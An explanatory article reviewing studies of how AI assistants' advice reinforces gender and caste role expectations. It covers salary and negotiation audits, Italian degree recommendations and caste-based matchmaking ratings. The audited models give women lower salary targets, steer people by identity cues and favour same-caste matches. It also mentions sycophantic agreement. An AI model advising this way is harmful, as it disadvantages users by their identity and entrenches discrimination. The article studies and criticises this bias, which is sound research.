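# When AI Advice Reinforces the Social Roles People Are Expected to Occupy

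## Social roles and what it means for advice to reinforce them

Some people ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini what they should do with their lives. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) puts such requests at about 6% of conversations with Claude. Many of the decisions users ask about arise from a position they hold in a family or society, such as wife, eldest son or member of a caste. Other people expect whoever holds the position to fulfill certain duties, and an assistant's answer can add weight to those expectations. Role reinforcement is advice that makes a person more likely to follow such an expectation for reasons other than that person's own considered aims.

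Suppose a woman who married six months ago asks an assistant whether she should keep her job. She gives only her first name, which suggests that she is a woman. If the assistant would give a newly married man with the same job a different answer, its answer to her depended on her sex.

Now suppose she adds that she is from India. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put ten personal dilemmas to three leading models, including one very close to hers. Two other models graded each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist, roughly "put the group first") to 5 (strongly individualist). The answers averaged 4.23 when the request named no country, 3.05 when it included the sentence "I am from India", and 4.40 when it named Germany instead. Each average covers only thirty answers. The graders also knew the country, so part of the gap may come from the grading rather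 than the advice.

A wife might also say what she thinks of the expectation that she stay at home. "My husband wants me to stop work and I don't want to" and "we both want me at home" describe the same expectation, but they call for different help.

### What people do and what they should do

A social role is a position, such as wife or eldest son, that others attach duties and limits to. A role expectation is a belief about what the person in that position should do. Eagly, Wood and Johannesen-Schmidt (2004), in *Implications for the Partner Preferences of Women and Men*, use "role" for the shared expectations themselves. Keeping the position and the expectation separate helps when judging advice, because someone can be a wife and reject most of what people expect of wives.

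Eagly and her co-authors call roles based on sex, age, race or social class "diffuse" because they apply in almost every situation. A specific role, such as mother or bank teller, matters mainly in one setting. The two kinds can combine. For example, people expect a male manager to be more assertive than a female manager in the same job.

The psychologist Alice Eagly's social role theory traces expectations about women and men to the division of labour. In most societies women do more of the childcare and men hold more of the positions of authority. Eagly and Wood attribute this to childbearing and nursing, to men's size and strength, and to the way both interact with the local economy. People then infer character from the work, and assume that those who look after children are caring and those who give orders are forceful. In an experiment by Hoffman and Hurst that Eagly and colleagues describe,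 participants learned that two groups, "city workers" and "child raisers", had comparable traits, but still ascribed assertive traits to the city workers and nurturing ones to the child raisers.

Wood and Eagly (2012) argue in *Biosocial Construction of Sex Differences and Similarities in Behavior* that people come to see the typical attributes of each sex as admirable, reward those who conform and penalise those who don't. Many people also hold themselves to this standard. A woman who leaves her job after her wedding may be trying to avoid her in-laws' anger or to live up to her own idea of a good wife. Either way, onlookers see another wife at home, which reinforces the belief that wives belong there.

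Psychologists distinguish descriptive expectations, about what people in a role usually do ("most wives here stop working"), from prescriptive ones, about what they should do ("a wife should put the household first"). Only prescriptive beliefs are role expectations in the sense above. Koenig (2018) explains in *Comparing Prescriptive and Descriptive Gender Stereotypes About Children, Adults, and the Elderly* that people are surprised when someone defies a descriptive belief, but react with anger and moral outrage when someone defies a prescriptive one. Koenig's own three studies, with US participants, found that the prescriptions for men were generally stricter and more numerous than those for women. A husband who asks whether to give up his career for the children also faces a role expectation.

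The two kinds of belief can also diverge. *Obituaries of Female and Male Leaders From 1974 to 2016* suggests that beliefs about what women are like changed over those decades, while beliefs about what they should be like remained stable.

This matters for advice because someone who asks "What should I do?" wants a prescription. A model may have learned only that many newly married women in some country leave work. That descriptive pattern reveals very little about the particular woman asking for advice, but if it changes the model's recommendation, she receives it as a prescription.

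A society's expectations also don't show what any one member thinks. Ipsos surveyed 23,268 adults online in 29 countries for *International Women's Day 2026* (2026). King's College London's *Almost a third of Gen Z men agree a wife should obey* (2026) reports that, on average, 17% said women should do most of the childcare, but 35% thought people in their country expect women to take the main responsibility for it. In Great Britain the figures were 14% and 43%. So correctly guessing what a user's society expects can still lead to a wrong guess about what the user thinks.

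India is a harder test because support for traditional roles there is broad. In Pew Research Center's face-to-face survey of 29,999 Indian adults in 2019 and 2020, 80% agreed that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are few, and 89% of men and 86% of women agreed that a wife must always obey her husband. Yet *How Indians View Gender Roles* (Evans, Sahgal and colleagues, 2022) reports that in a separate 2019 survey, only four in ten Indians said a marriage is more satisfying when the husband provides and the wife keeps house. An assistant that assumed a user would be happier at home because she is from India would misjudge most of those respondents.

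### Caste, filial duty and class

Eagly developed her theory for gender. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology credits Koenig with extending it to other social groups. The expectations attached to caste, birth order and class each have their own history.

Caste is a system of ranked hereditary groups, chiefly in South Asia, that has long linked birth to occupation, status and permitted social contact. Marriage within one's own caste (endogamy) keeps the groups distinct, so the most familiar caste expectation is about whom to marry. A surname alone can signal a person's caste.

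Filial duty is what children owe their parents, above all support in old age. Who carries it often depends on birth order and sex, and in many families it falls to the eldest son. In one dilemma from the audit by Jeripity Venkata, an eldest child has a career-changing offer abroad. Relatives and the community say the child has a duty to stay, while the parents say they will manage but are visibly struggling.

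Class is a person's place in an economic and social order, which others usually infer from occupation, education, income or family wealth. The expectations attached to it are usually assumptions about which ambitions are realistic rather than rules. For example, people may assume that a cleaner's daughter will want a short course near home and that a surgeon's daughter will want a degree from a famous university.

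### How an assistant comes to give advice

A large language model, the system underlying an AI assistant, generates its answer about marriage and work rather than retrieving one a programmer wrote in advance. It first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and it learns about wives from the novels, advice columns, forum arguments and sermons in that text. Some passages describe how wives behave and others prescribe how they should behave, with no reliable label to distinguish them.

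The developer then trains the model on ratings. The model produces several answers to a request, people or another model score them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Anthropic, for example, has had a separate copy of Claude grade pairs of Claude's answers to relationship questions. If raters prefer answers that sound right for "someone like her", the model can learn to produce them.

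When the woman types her question, the assistant also uses the developer's standing instructions, the earlier conversation and, in many products, stored facts such as her name. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) points out that whenever a request is not the first in a conversation, the earlier messages contain markers of identity. She may have revealed her sex, age or background without meaning to.

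In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tested whether hints about a user's identity change a model's recommendations. They gave five small models conversations that ended in a request for film recommendations. Each conversation containing hints, such as a festival, a dish or a hobby, was paired with a neutral one on the same topics, and neither version named the user's identity. Hints associated with Black users and hints associated with children shifted the recommendations of all five models, while hints associated with White users shifted none. Film recommendations are very different from marriage advice, and these models are far weaker than the leading assistants, but the experiment shows that a model can tailor its suggestions to an identity the user never stated.

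### Inferred, contested and endorsed roles

An *inferred role* is a role expectation that the assistant introduces when the user has mentioned none. The assistant bases it on an *identity cue*, a word in the request from which a model can infer who is asking, such as a name, pronoun, caste label or parent's job. The clearest example is in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026), which asked four models to advise job candidates who differed only in first name and matching pronouns. The models gave higher priority to parental leave and remote work for the women, and to company shares and relocation help for the men, although the requests contained nothing about children, family duties or preferences.

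Such advice could be defended as a sensible forecast, since women may, on average, care more about flexible work. Born and colleagues consider this and reply that an average gives no information about a person who has revealed no preference, and that women's preferences partly reflect the caring duties and workplace norms they anticipate. The reply seems right for advice in particular, because an assistant that lacks the information can ask for it.

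A *stated role* is an expectation that the user describes in the request, and it is contested if she resists it. In the marriage dilemma that Jeripity Venkata used, the husband wants his wife at home, both families back him, and she does not want to give up a career that took her years to build. An assistant can tell her that refusing may bring a long quarrel, and this does not reinforce the role because she can use that fact for her own ends. The assistant reinforces the role if it treats the family's wish as a reason that should outweigh her own.

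She endorses the role if she accepts it. For example, she and her husband may have agreed that she will run the household, which she has wanted to do for years, and she asks how to resign on good terms. Helping with her resignation letter serves her own aim, so it is not role reinforcement, even if the result is traditional. But it can be difficult to judge whether her wish is "considered". It may be an adaptive preference, meaning one formed by adjusting to restricted options, and philosophers disagree about what an adviser should do in that case.

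The three cases also differ in how they relate to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the facts support. A sycophantic assistant would agree with the wife who endorses the role as readily as with the wife who contests it, so its advice would reinforce the role in one conversation and undermine it in the other. When the user has stated no view, as in the job-candidate test, the assistant has nothing to agree with, so something other than sycophancy must explain the slant.

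### Paired-prompt audits

Most of the evidence on role reinforcement comes from paired-prompt audits. A researcher writes a request, makes a copy that differs only in one identity cue, sends both to a model and compares the answers. The method is based on studies of discrimination in which researchers send employers matching applications under different names.

A single answer is weak evidence that a model has inferred a social role. *Acmite* (2026), a paper on reducing gender bias in language models, prints one model's continuation of a story in which a husband and wife receive equally attractive promotions in different cities. The husband moves and the wife stays, which looks like an inferred role, but the same model might have had the wife move on the next attempt. An audit therefore repeats each request many times and compares averages. It should also vary the names, in case one of them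 carries associations with age, race or class. For *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) wrote four student biographies, each in a male and a female version, and generated career plans for them under a hundred names of each gender.

If only the cue differs and the averages differ reliably, the cue caused the difference. The audit does not show where in the model's history the slant arose. Born and colleagues say theirs cannot determine whether it came from the training text, the ratings or the standing instructions. The audit also does not measure whether anyone follows the advice, so it cannot by itself establish role reinforcement, which by definition requires that advice influence someone.

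In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) found that how a request signalled the user's race mattered more than which race it signalled. They ran 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice, using cues such as a stored note with a first name, an explicit label, a dialect and a past conversation. They measured how far each cue shifted the answer to every request, then checked whether the shifts matched across cues. Black and White versions of the same kind of cue produced nearly identical patterns, with a correlation of about 0.98. Different kinds of cue for the same group correlated at only about 0.66. An audit that uses only names may therefore miss effects that a dialect or an explicit label would reveal.

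An assistant could also pass a paired-prompt audit and still reinforce roles. If it told all users to do what their families expect, its answers would match whatever name the prompt used. When the prompt states the role, a more informative comparison keeps the woman, the husband and the job the same and changes only whether she wants to keep working.

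## How gender cues change advice about careers and pay

Pay is a good subject for a paired-prompt audit because the answer is a number and even a small gap shows up after enough repetitions. US workers also use ChatGPT to find out what a job is likely to pay before they apply or negotiate, according to HR Dive, which cites OpenAI.

Researchers have audited salary advice since at least 2024. Born and colleagues extended the audits to the other terms a candidate might negotiate, such as leave, hours and company shares. Many of those terms involve assumptions about who will look after the children.

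### Salary targets and negotiating priorities

To make the requests in their first study realistic, Born and colleagues based the wording on a trial in which mid-level and senior professionals used an AI negotiation coach during executive courses at two US universities. Each simulated user stated a gender, an age (35 or 45) and one of three jobs: marketing manager, IT manager or management consultant. Across 6,000 requests, the recommended target salary was $2,408 higher on average for men, and it was higher for men in all six combinations of age and job.

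The answers also listed other things to negotiate. Standard items such as health and retirement benefits came up about equally often for women and men, but less standard ones didn't. Advice to women contained 80% of the mentions of childcare support and 69% of the mentions of parental leave. Advice to men contained 61% of the mentions of stock options and 89% of the mentions of client engagement. These percentages don't show how often each item came up overall, so even an item with a high percentage may have been suggested rarely.

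The second study, by Born and colleagues, was a stricter test because they registered their hypotheses in advance and signalled gender only through first names and matching pronouns. They sent 20,000 requests to each of four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. All four recommended higher salaries for men, with gaps ranging from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude. The pooled gap was $5,820, but the researchers play this figure down because it depends on how the models are weighted. The models also gave men more room to bargain. Claude, for example, recommended a salary range $60,596 wide for men and $53,704 wide for women.

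Each model then ranked 25 employment terms, which the researchers had taken from the answers in the first study, by how important they should be to the candidate. The researchers summarised the rankings as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means the models tended to rank the term higher for women, and a ratio below 1 means they tended to rank it higher for men.

| Employment term | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
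| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 |
| Salary increases | 0.75 |
| Technology and equipment | 0.75 |
| Severance package | 0.73 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Stock options or equity | 0.61 |

If a term has an even chance of reaching the top half of a man's list, an odds ratio of 2.32 would give it about a 70% chance of doing so on a woman's list, and 0.61 would give it about 38%. Ten terms ranked reliably higher for women and fourteen for men, though many of the differences were modest. Only wellness programmes showed no reliable difference.

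To test whether the pattern followed social roles, Born and colleagues asked 500 US adults to rate how strongly they associated each term with a breadwinner (-10) or a caregiver (+10). They compared these ratings with how much more important the models made each term for men than for women. The correlation was -0.71, meaning that the more people associated a term with caregiving, the more the models favoured it for women. With only 25 terms, the strength of the link is uncertain (95% interval -0.86 to -0.45), but the direction is clear and held for all four models.

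The requests were in English and concerned US jobs, and the second study used only stereotypically White names. Raters in a country with long statutory parental leave might not think a caregiver has to bargain for leave. Developers update their models often, so the dollar figures describe only the four versions tested.

### How reasonable suggestions can steer someone

Nothing on these lists is bad advice. Parental leave is worth having, and so are company shares. The steering comes from the order.

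Suppose a 35-year-old marketing manager has a job offer and asks an assistant how to prepare for the negotiation. The assistant lists two dozen things she could ask for, starting with remote work and parental leave, with equity further down. Few people bring that many requests to one meeting, so she takes the first four or five, looks up what similar firms offer on those, and prepares her arguments. The employer agrees to two remote days a week but doesn't bring up shares, because she hasn't asked. A man with the same offer and experience gets a list with equity near the top, and he comes away with shares but no remote days.

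Both candidates may be pleased with the result, but the difference between them can grow. Born and colleagues point out that equity, client-facing work and mobility help people build wealth, skills and contacts, which lead to promotion. If these two candidates were married to each other and had a child, the one with remote days and longer leave would be the obvious person to stay at home, even though nobody had told her that mothers should.

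The pay gap from a lower salary target can also grow over time. MIT Sloan (2026) describes MBA graduates who didn't negotiate and started on $6,450 a year less than those who did. With 5% annual raises, that difference adds up to about $779,000 over 40 years. By the same calculation, the gap in Llama's advice would add up to about $190,000 and the gap in Claude's to about $1.9 million. These estimates assume that a lower target reduces starting salary by the same amount and that no later job makes up the difference. They give a reason to care about starting pay, but they are poor forecasts of what any one woman would lose.

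The marketing manager is unlikely to notice any of this. She sees one answer in which every item is sensible and nothing is false. She could resend the request under a man's name, but a model's answers vary between attempts. In the second study, the salary gaps ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations across models. If the recommendations follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man's target would be higher than a randomly chosen woman's about 54% to 65% of the time. A single comparison would therefore often show no gap, or one in her favour. Employers usually have the records to compare what they offer women and men, as Born and colleagues note, but a candidate never sees the advice her male counterpart received.

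### Do the models simply predict what women want?

Born and colleagues consider whether the models are accurately predicting that, on average, women care more about flexibility and men care more about pay.

That explanation could account for the high ranking of parental leave, but the lower salary target is harder to explain, since hardly anyone prefers less money for the same job. Some women might trade pay for flexibility, but the models set the salary target in a separate task that didn't offer that trade. Claude's pay gap was also ten times Llama's for equivalent candidates, so the models can't all have been predicting the same thing accurately.

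Some evidence also suggests that models get facts about women and work wrong. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) compares models' stories about fictional workers with US employment statistics. It identifies a group of occupations that the model associated with women before fine-tuning, although most workers in them are men. Stories are very different from advice, but these show that a model's associations can differ from the statistics.

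The human ratings don't show whether the models are stereotyping or accurately predicting what people want. The 500 raters judged which terms go with breadwinning and which with caregiving, but they weren't asked what they wanted from a job. If women's and men's real preferences divide along the same lines, there would be a strong correlation in either case. A better test would compare the models' rankings with what women and men in those three jobs want.

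Even if the prediction were accurate, Born and colleagues would object because the models would be engaging in what economists call statistical discrimination. This means treating an individual according to a group's average because information about the individual is missing. Insurers do this when they charge all young drivers more. An insurer can't easily find out which young drivers will crash, but an assistant can ask the user for the missing information.

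This reply is less convincing for the ranking task, which didn't let the models ask questions. Any ranking for a stranger relies on some average. A list that ignores gender uses the average for everyone, so it will be wrong for many people, but it will serve a woman who wants equity as well as a man who wants equity. Even if the averages are accurate, lists that differ by gender give her worse advice than him, and give a man who wants parental leave worse advice than a woman who wants it.

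Some evidence supports Born and colleagues' other reply, that preferences depend on circumstances. They cite Amen Jalal's working paper *Screening women out?* (2026), in which women's and men's stated preferences for family-friendly terms differ less when the long-term cost in pay is made obvious. This suggests that some women choose flexibility without clearly seeing how much pay they give up. If so, a model that copies their choices is reproducing decisions made without that information.

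Cullen (2025) describes two field experiments on negotiation with more than 3,100 job seekers in the US technology sector. Light encouragement led more people to negotiate and raised their pay gains, and women responded more strongly than men. A large discount on negotiation coaching did not significantly change how many people tried to negotiate. A model that had learned from past behaviour that women ask for less would underestimate how often they negotiate after light encouragement. The experiments concern whether people negotiate rather than which terms they choose, so they support the argument about salary targets better than the argument about leave.

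This doesn't mean an assistant should push women towards equity. A woman who expects to do most of the childcare may badly need leave, whatever social pressures produced that expectation, and she would be right to resent an adviser who left it out. The assistant should ask her what matters most and tell her what she would likely give up with each option. If she then chooses flexible hours, it can help her get them without having assumed anything from her name.

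### Earlier audits of salary advice

The first large audits found smaller or less consistent gaps. In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024), Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues asked four versions of ChatGPT to recommend an opening salary offer for a recent graduate joining Google. They varied the candidate's pronouns, university and degree subject, and sent 98,800 requests to each version. When the candidate was asking for advice, all four versions recommended more for "he" than for "she", but the difference was only about $1,000, or 1%.

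Other details affected the recommended salary far more than pronouns did. GPT-4 recommended about $28,000 less for a literature graduate than for a computer science graduate. Naming Hogwarts, the fictional school of wizardry, raised the average recommendation by about $1,400 compared with naming no university, more than using a male pronoun did. When the employer asked for advice, neither GPT-4 nor GPT-4o showed a significant gap between "he" and "she".

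In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) compared salary advice with other tests for bias. In one experiment, they told models to answer multiple-choice exam questions as a man, a woman, or a member of various ethnic and migrant groups. Only 5 of 720 comparisons showed a significant difference in accuracy, and only 2 remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

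In another experiment, a user stated their sex and asked whether their answer was correct. Where the difference was significant, the models accepted the woman's answer more often than the man's, even when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that the models may agree more readily with people from groups that are usually stereotyped.

The salary test produced clearer differences between groups. The simulated user was applying for a junior or senior post in Denver, in one of five fields, and asked what salary to request. The researchers ran every combination 30 times on Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B. They found significant differences in 111 of 400 comparisons (27.8%), and in several of these the models suggested substantially lower salaries for women. Only one comparison in ten was between a man and a woman, and the rest were between ethnic groups or between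 expatriates, migrants and refugees, so the 27.8% doesn't measure gender bias. The researchers also combined the identities with the highest average salaries into one persona and those with the lowest into another. The "male Asian expatriate" received significantly higher figures than the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests.

TNW's news article *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025) gives a more dramatic example, in which OpenAI's o3 model recommended a salary of $280,000 to a woman and $400,000 to a man with the same profile. But o3 wasn't one of the models in the paper, and the example is a single pair of answers.

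The difference between $1,000 in 2024 and $15,915 in 2026 is not evidence of a trend, because Geiger and colleagues asked about a new graduate, Born and colleagues asked about experienced managers, and the two studies used different models.

### Italian word endings and degree choices

In many languages a user can't describe herself without revealing her gender. An Italian who writes "I am a student and I am undecided" has to choose between *studente* and *studentessa*, and between *indeciso* and *indecisa*, unless she uses one of the newer neutral spellings. *Beyond Names* (Benedetto, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those endings change the university courses a model recommends.

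Researchers wrote 639 versions of a student's request for five degree course recommendations, using masculine, feminine and neutral forms, with and without first names. None of the versions mentioned interests or grades. The researchers ran each version several times on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for a total of 6,570 requests. In the example they printed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended computer engineering and economics to both a male and a female student. The male student's other three courses were medicine, communication and biotechnology, while the female student's were nursing, linguistic mediation and psychology.

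The researchers scored each list for its emphasis on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). A STEM course earned 5 points in first place, 4 in second, and so on, so a list with only STEM courses scored 15. Lists for masculine and neutral wording rarely scored below about 4, while about 7% of the lists for feminine wording scored 0 or 1.

The researchers then calculated how far the scores in one group would have to move, on average, to match those in another. The distance between feminine and masculine wording was 1.20 points. Requests with no information about the student produced scores much closer to those for masculine wording (0.36 points away) than to those for feminine wording (0.86), so the models treated an unspecified student more like a man. Masculine wording also led to a narrower range of subjects, so men may be disadvantaged too.

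Adding a typical male or female first name increased the distance from 1.20 to 1.73 points. Word endings alone accounted for 61% to 76% of the difference seen with names, depending on the measure. An Italian user who removes her name from a request would therefore remove only part of the gender cue.

The average combines very different results for different ways of asking. When the request began with the equivalent of "I am a student", the gap between masculine and feminine wording was only 0.50 points on a 15-point scale. When a parent asked about a son or daughter, it was 0.57. It reached 2.62 when the request told the model "You are a student", which a researcher might write to set up a simulation but few people would write to ask for advice. The small 0.50-point gap is therefore the result most relevant to real students.

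Benedetto and colleagues interpret the contrast as a sign that training has suppressed the bias in ordinary requests without removing the underlying association. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't examine the training. Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Real students would usually mention a subject they like, and the researchers leave open whether that would outweigh the grammatical cue.

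### Tests that find no gap or the opposite one

Models often favour women when advising employers on hiring. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave seven older models 120 résumés under different names or pronouns and asked them to act as a hiring manager. Women were about 14% more likely to get the job than otherwise identical men, and the models generally rated women as better qualified. But every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay on average.

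Pooled across industries, that pay gap was under 3 cents on the dollar, and the largest in any field was 11 cents. Gerszberg and colleagues point out that the US gap was 16 cents in 2024, but that figure compares women and men in different jobs. These candidates had the same résumés, so their qualifications don't justify even a 3-cent gap. Asking the models to explain their reasoning, or to uphold diversity and fairness, didn't reliably reduce the differences.

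Other hiring studies report a similar preference for women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an audit by Wang and colleagues in which seven of ten models were significantly biased against men in at least one of three industries. The paper also mentions a contrary finding and suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how the task is framed and on gendered language in the job description.

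These results don't contradict the audit of negotiation advice, because judging whether a candidate is good enough is a different task from helping a candidate decide what to pursue. A model can rate a woman as highly qualified and still advise her as if she wanted parental leave more than shares. A developer who tests only for unfair hiring decisions would miss this problem.

Some tests of career advice also found no gender difference. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, a model given neutral instructions for writing students' career plans assigned stereotypically male occupations to 67.5% of female students and the same share of male students. It hardly ever suggested a stereotypically female occupation to either group.

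*Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (Bolzoni and Capraro, 2026) is the broadest comparison of more recent models. It covers ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026. In the first task, each model read a sentence written as if by a child, such as one about a favourite doll or action figure, and invented a writer for it. Two models, one of them Claude Sonnet 4.6, attributed "masculine" sentences to girls more often than "feminine" sentences to boys. Three models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, did the reverse. The other five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, showed no significant difference.

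Bolzoni and Capraro tested whether models cross gender lines more readily in one direction than in the other. The null result for Claude Fable 5 means that it did so equally rarely in both, and its answers matched the stereotype nearly nine times in ten. A model that links dolls with girls this consistently could also link a woman's name with childcare, although this task doesn't test that.

Balance on one task also doesn't carry over to another. In the second task, models rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that abusing someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse would be acceptable. GPT-5.5, which had shown no imbalance with the children's sentences, averaged 1.04 when the victim was a woman and 6.10 when the victim was a man. A balanced result on either task is therefore weak evidence about how a model would advise a woman on a job offer. Bolzoni and Capraro didn't ask models for career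 advice, and the salary and degree audits didn't include GPT-5.5 or Claude Fable 5.

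## Caste in advice about marriage and money

The jurist B. R. Ambedkar, a Dalit, saw endogamy, or marriage within one's caste, as the mechanism that sustains the caste system. An assistant that steers many users towards partners of their own caste helps keep the castes separate in the next generation.

The classical caste scheme ranks four groups: Brahmins (priests and teachers), Kshatriyas (rulers and warriors), Vaishyas (traders) and Shudras (labourers). Dalits, whom others used to call "untouchables", fall outside and below all four. Each group contains many smaller castes. *Sima Alunty* (Naik, Kar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 survey in which only about 5% of Indian marriages were between castes. Couples who marry across the widest gaps in rank are sometimes expelled from their community or murdered.

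### An audit of matchmaking

Naik and colleagues tested whether models favour same-caste matches. They took 100 men's and 100 women's profiles from Shaadi.com, a large Indian matrimonial website, and removed identifying details. They made a version of each profile for every combination of five castes and five income bands, 5,000 versions in all. Each model rated every version from the point of view of a 25-year-old of the opposite sex, once as a member of each caste, which produced 25,000 sets of ratings per model.

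The prompt described the 25-year-old as "open to love" but from "a traditional family". It asked for scores from 1 to 10 for social acceptance, cultural compatibility and marital stability. It didn't say the family opposed marriage outside the caste, so the model had to supply that expectation, although "traditional" is a strong hint.

OpenAI's GPT-5-nano produced these results for a Brahmin man:

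| Woman's caste | Social acceptance | Cultural compatibility | Marital stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brahmin | 9.76 | 8.96 | 9.08 |
| Kshatriya | 7.08 | 6.81 | 7.99 |
| Vaishya | 6.90 | 6.62 | 7.87 |
| Shudra | 6.56 | 6.38 | 7.55 |
| Dalit | 6.45 | 6.54 | 7.46 |

The figures are regression estimates that adjust for age, education and other details, so the gaps between them mean more than the levels. Most of the fall in social acceptance is between a Brahmin woman and a Kshatriya woman, who scores 2.68 points lower. A Dalit woman scores only 0.63 points below a Kshatriya woman. Caste has about half as large an effect on predicted stability. When the model took the point of view of a Brahmin woman, social acceptance fell further, from 8.18 with a Brahmin man to 4.11 with a Dalit man.

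Naik and colleagues also estimated how much the social acceptance score falls with each step between two castes. For men considering women, it fell by 1.39 points per step in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.04 in GPT-5-nano, 0.92 in Meta's Llama 4 and 0.21 in Alibaba's Qwen. The Qwen model was very small and may have been too weak to make much use of the caste labels, so its small drop is poor evidence that anyone had removed the bias. It also gave a Dalit woman a lower score for cultural compatibility with a Brahmin man than it gave a Brahmin woman (8.60 against 10.04).

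The fifth model, BharatGPT, was built for Indian languages and settings but did no better. It scored the social acceptance of a Brahmin man's marriage at 5.49 with a Brahmin woman and 4.59 with a Dalit woman. For a Dalit man, the scores were 2.85 with a Brahmin woman and 4.14 with a Dalit woman. A Dalit man who married within his own group therefore still scored lower than a Brahmin man who married a Dalit woman.

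The income bands tested whether money makes up for caste, and for women's profiles it mostly didn't. In GPT-5-nano's ratings, moving a same-caste woman from the highest income band to the lowest reduced her social acceptance by about 0.3 points, while a single step in caste reduced it by about 1.0.

Naik and colleagues' conclusion that income has a comparatively weak effect throughout is less convincing for men. In Gemini's ratings, being in the lowest income band lowered a man's predicted marital stability by 2.67 points, nearly three times the effect of one step in caste. A low income made almost no difference to a woman's predicted stability. The ratings reflected a second role expectation alongside caste, that the husband should be the one who earns.

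### Caste rank and caste distance

A Dalit man gets his lowest scores when paired with a Brahmin woman. GPT-5-nano's average rating for a Dalit man was 4.63 with a Brahmin woman and 5.65 with a Shudra woman. In their discussion, Naik and colleagues describe a hierarchy in which models favour candidates from upper castes, but that preference alone would give him his highest scores with a Brahmin woman.

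Gemini's estimates for social acceptance show the pattern more fully. Each row is a man's caste and each column is a woman's. Some figures exceed 10 because they are regression estimates rather than scores Gemini gave.

| Man's caste | Brahmin | Kshatriya | Vaishya | Shudra | Dalit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brahmin | 10.72 | 8.45 | 7.94 | 6.52 | 6.09 |
| Kshatriya | 9.07 | 11.20 | 8.67 | 6.47 | 5.98 |
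| Vaishya | 8.35 | 8.05 | 10.72 | 6.65 | 6.01 |
| Shudra | 6.22 | 6.35 | 6.84 | 10.67 | 6.33 |
| Dalit | 5.97 | 6.01 | 6.20 | 7.61 | 11.33 |

Every man scores highest with a woman of his own caste. Scores for Brahmin men fall as the woman's caste gets lower, while scores for Dalit men rise. Distance between the two castes therefore matters a great deal, but so does rank. A Vaishya man is two steps from both a Brahmin woman and a Dalit woman, yet his match with the Brahmin woman scores 8.35 and his match with the Dalit woman scores 6.01. The paper's abstract describes this pattern more accurately than its discussion does: ratings fall with distance, higher castes generally do better at equal distance, and Dalits face an additional penalty.

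### Forecasting prejudice and recommending compliance

These scores are hard to interpret because a question about "social acceptance" sounds like it asks for a prediction. Many traditional Brahmin families would object to a Dalit daughter-in-law, and a model's answer may predict that objection correctly without endorsing it. Given how some families treat such couples, 6.45 out of 10 could even be too high.

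Some evidence fits this reading. Caste had its largest effect on social acceptance, where relatives' prejudice matters most directly, and its smallest on marital stability. Marriages in stories written by GPT-4 may also support it. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) examined these marriages using three of India's official categories: Scheduled Castes (mainly Dalits), Other Backward Classes (other disadvantaged castes) and General (the rest).

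GPT-4's stories contained far too many General-caste characters, but inter-caste marriages appeared about as often as they would if the model had chosen each bride and groom independently. If each category *i* makes up a share *p<sub>i</sub>* of the characters, the expected rate of inter-caste marriage is the sum of *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*). With shares of 80%, 15% and 5%, for example, a third of marriages would cross categories. The comparison with the matchmaking audit is loose because GPT-4 is older than the models tested there, but it suggests that their strong preference for same-caste matches may depend partly on being asked what a traditional family would accept.

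However, nobody has checked whether the scores match what real families do. The set-up also made caste unusually important. The model was given a full profile of one person, but only the other person's age, sex and caste, and the description "traditional family". Without the second person's interests, faith or home town, there was little except caste to compare. Someone asking an assistant about a real partner would usually give much more detail.

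Suppose a Brahmin engineer has been seeing a Dalit colleague for two years and asks an assistant how to tell his parents that the couple want to marry. The assistant replies that inter-caste marriages often face strong opposition, that family support matters for a lasting marriage, and that he might be happier with someone from a similar background. Even if the first two statements are true, the assistant hasn't answered his question, and it has treated his parents' likely objection as a reason to end the relationship.

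If he takes the advice, his parents' prejudice will have prevented the marriage before they have said anything. They might have changed their minds, since a forecast about traditional families in general can easily be wrong about one family. Each couple that gives up this way also helps keep inter-caste marriages rare, which makes the next discouraging forecast look accurate. Naik and colleagues warn of a similar loop, in which models learn from people's caste preferences and then reinforce them by making them look objective.

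A better answer would contain much of the same information. It could tell him that his parents may well object, that some families cut off or threaten a child who marries outside the caste, and that he can judge better than the assistant what his own family will do. It could ask whether he or his partner has reason to fear violence. Then it could help with what he asked: which relative to tell first, what to say, and how the couple would manage if his parents withdrew their support.

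He might still decide that the consequences of the match are too serious, but he would be making that decision himself, based on facts about other people's behaviour. The assistant would not have presented their prejudice as a flaw in the match.

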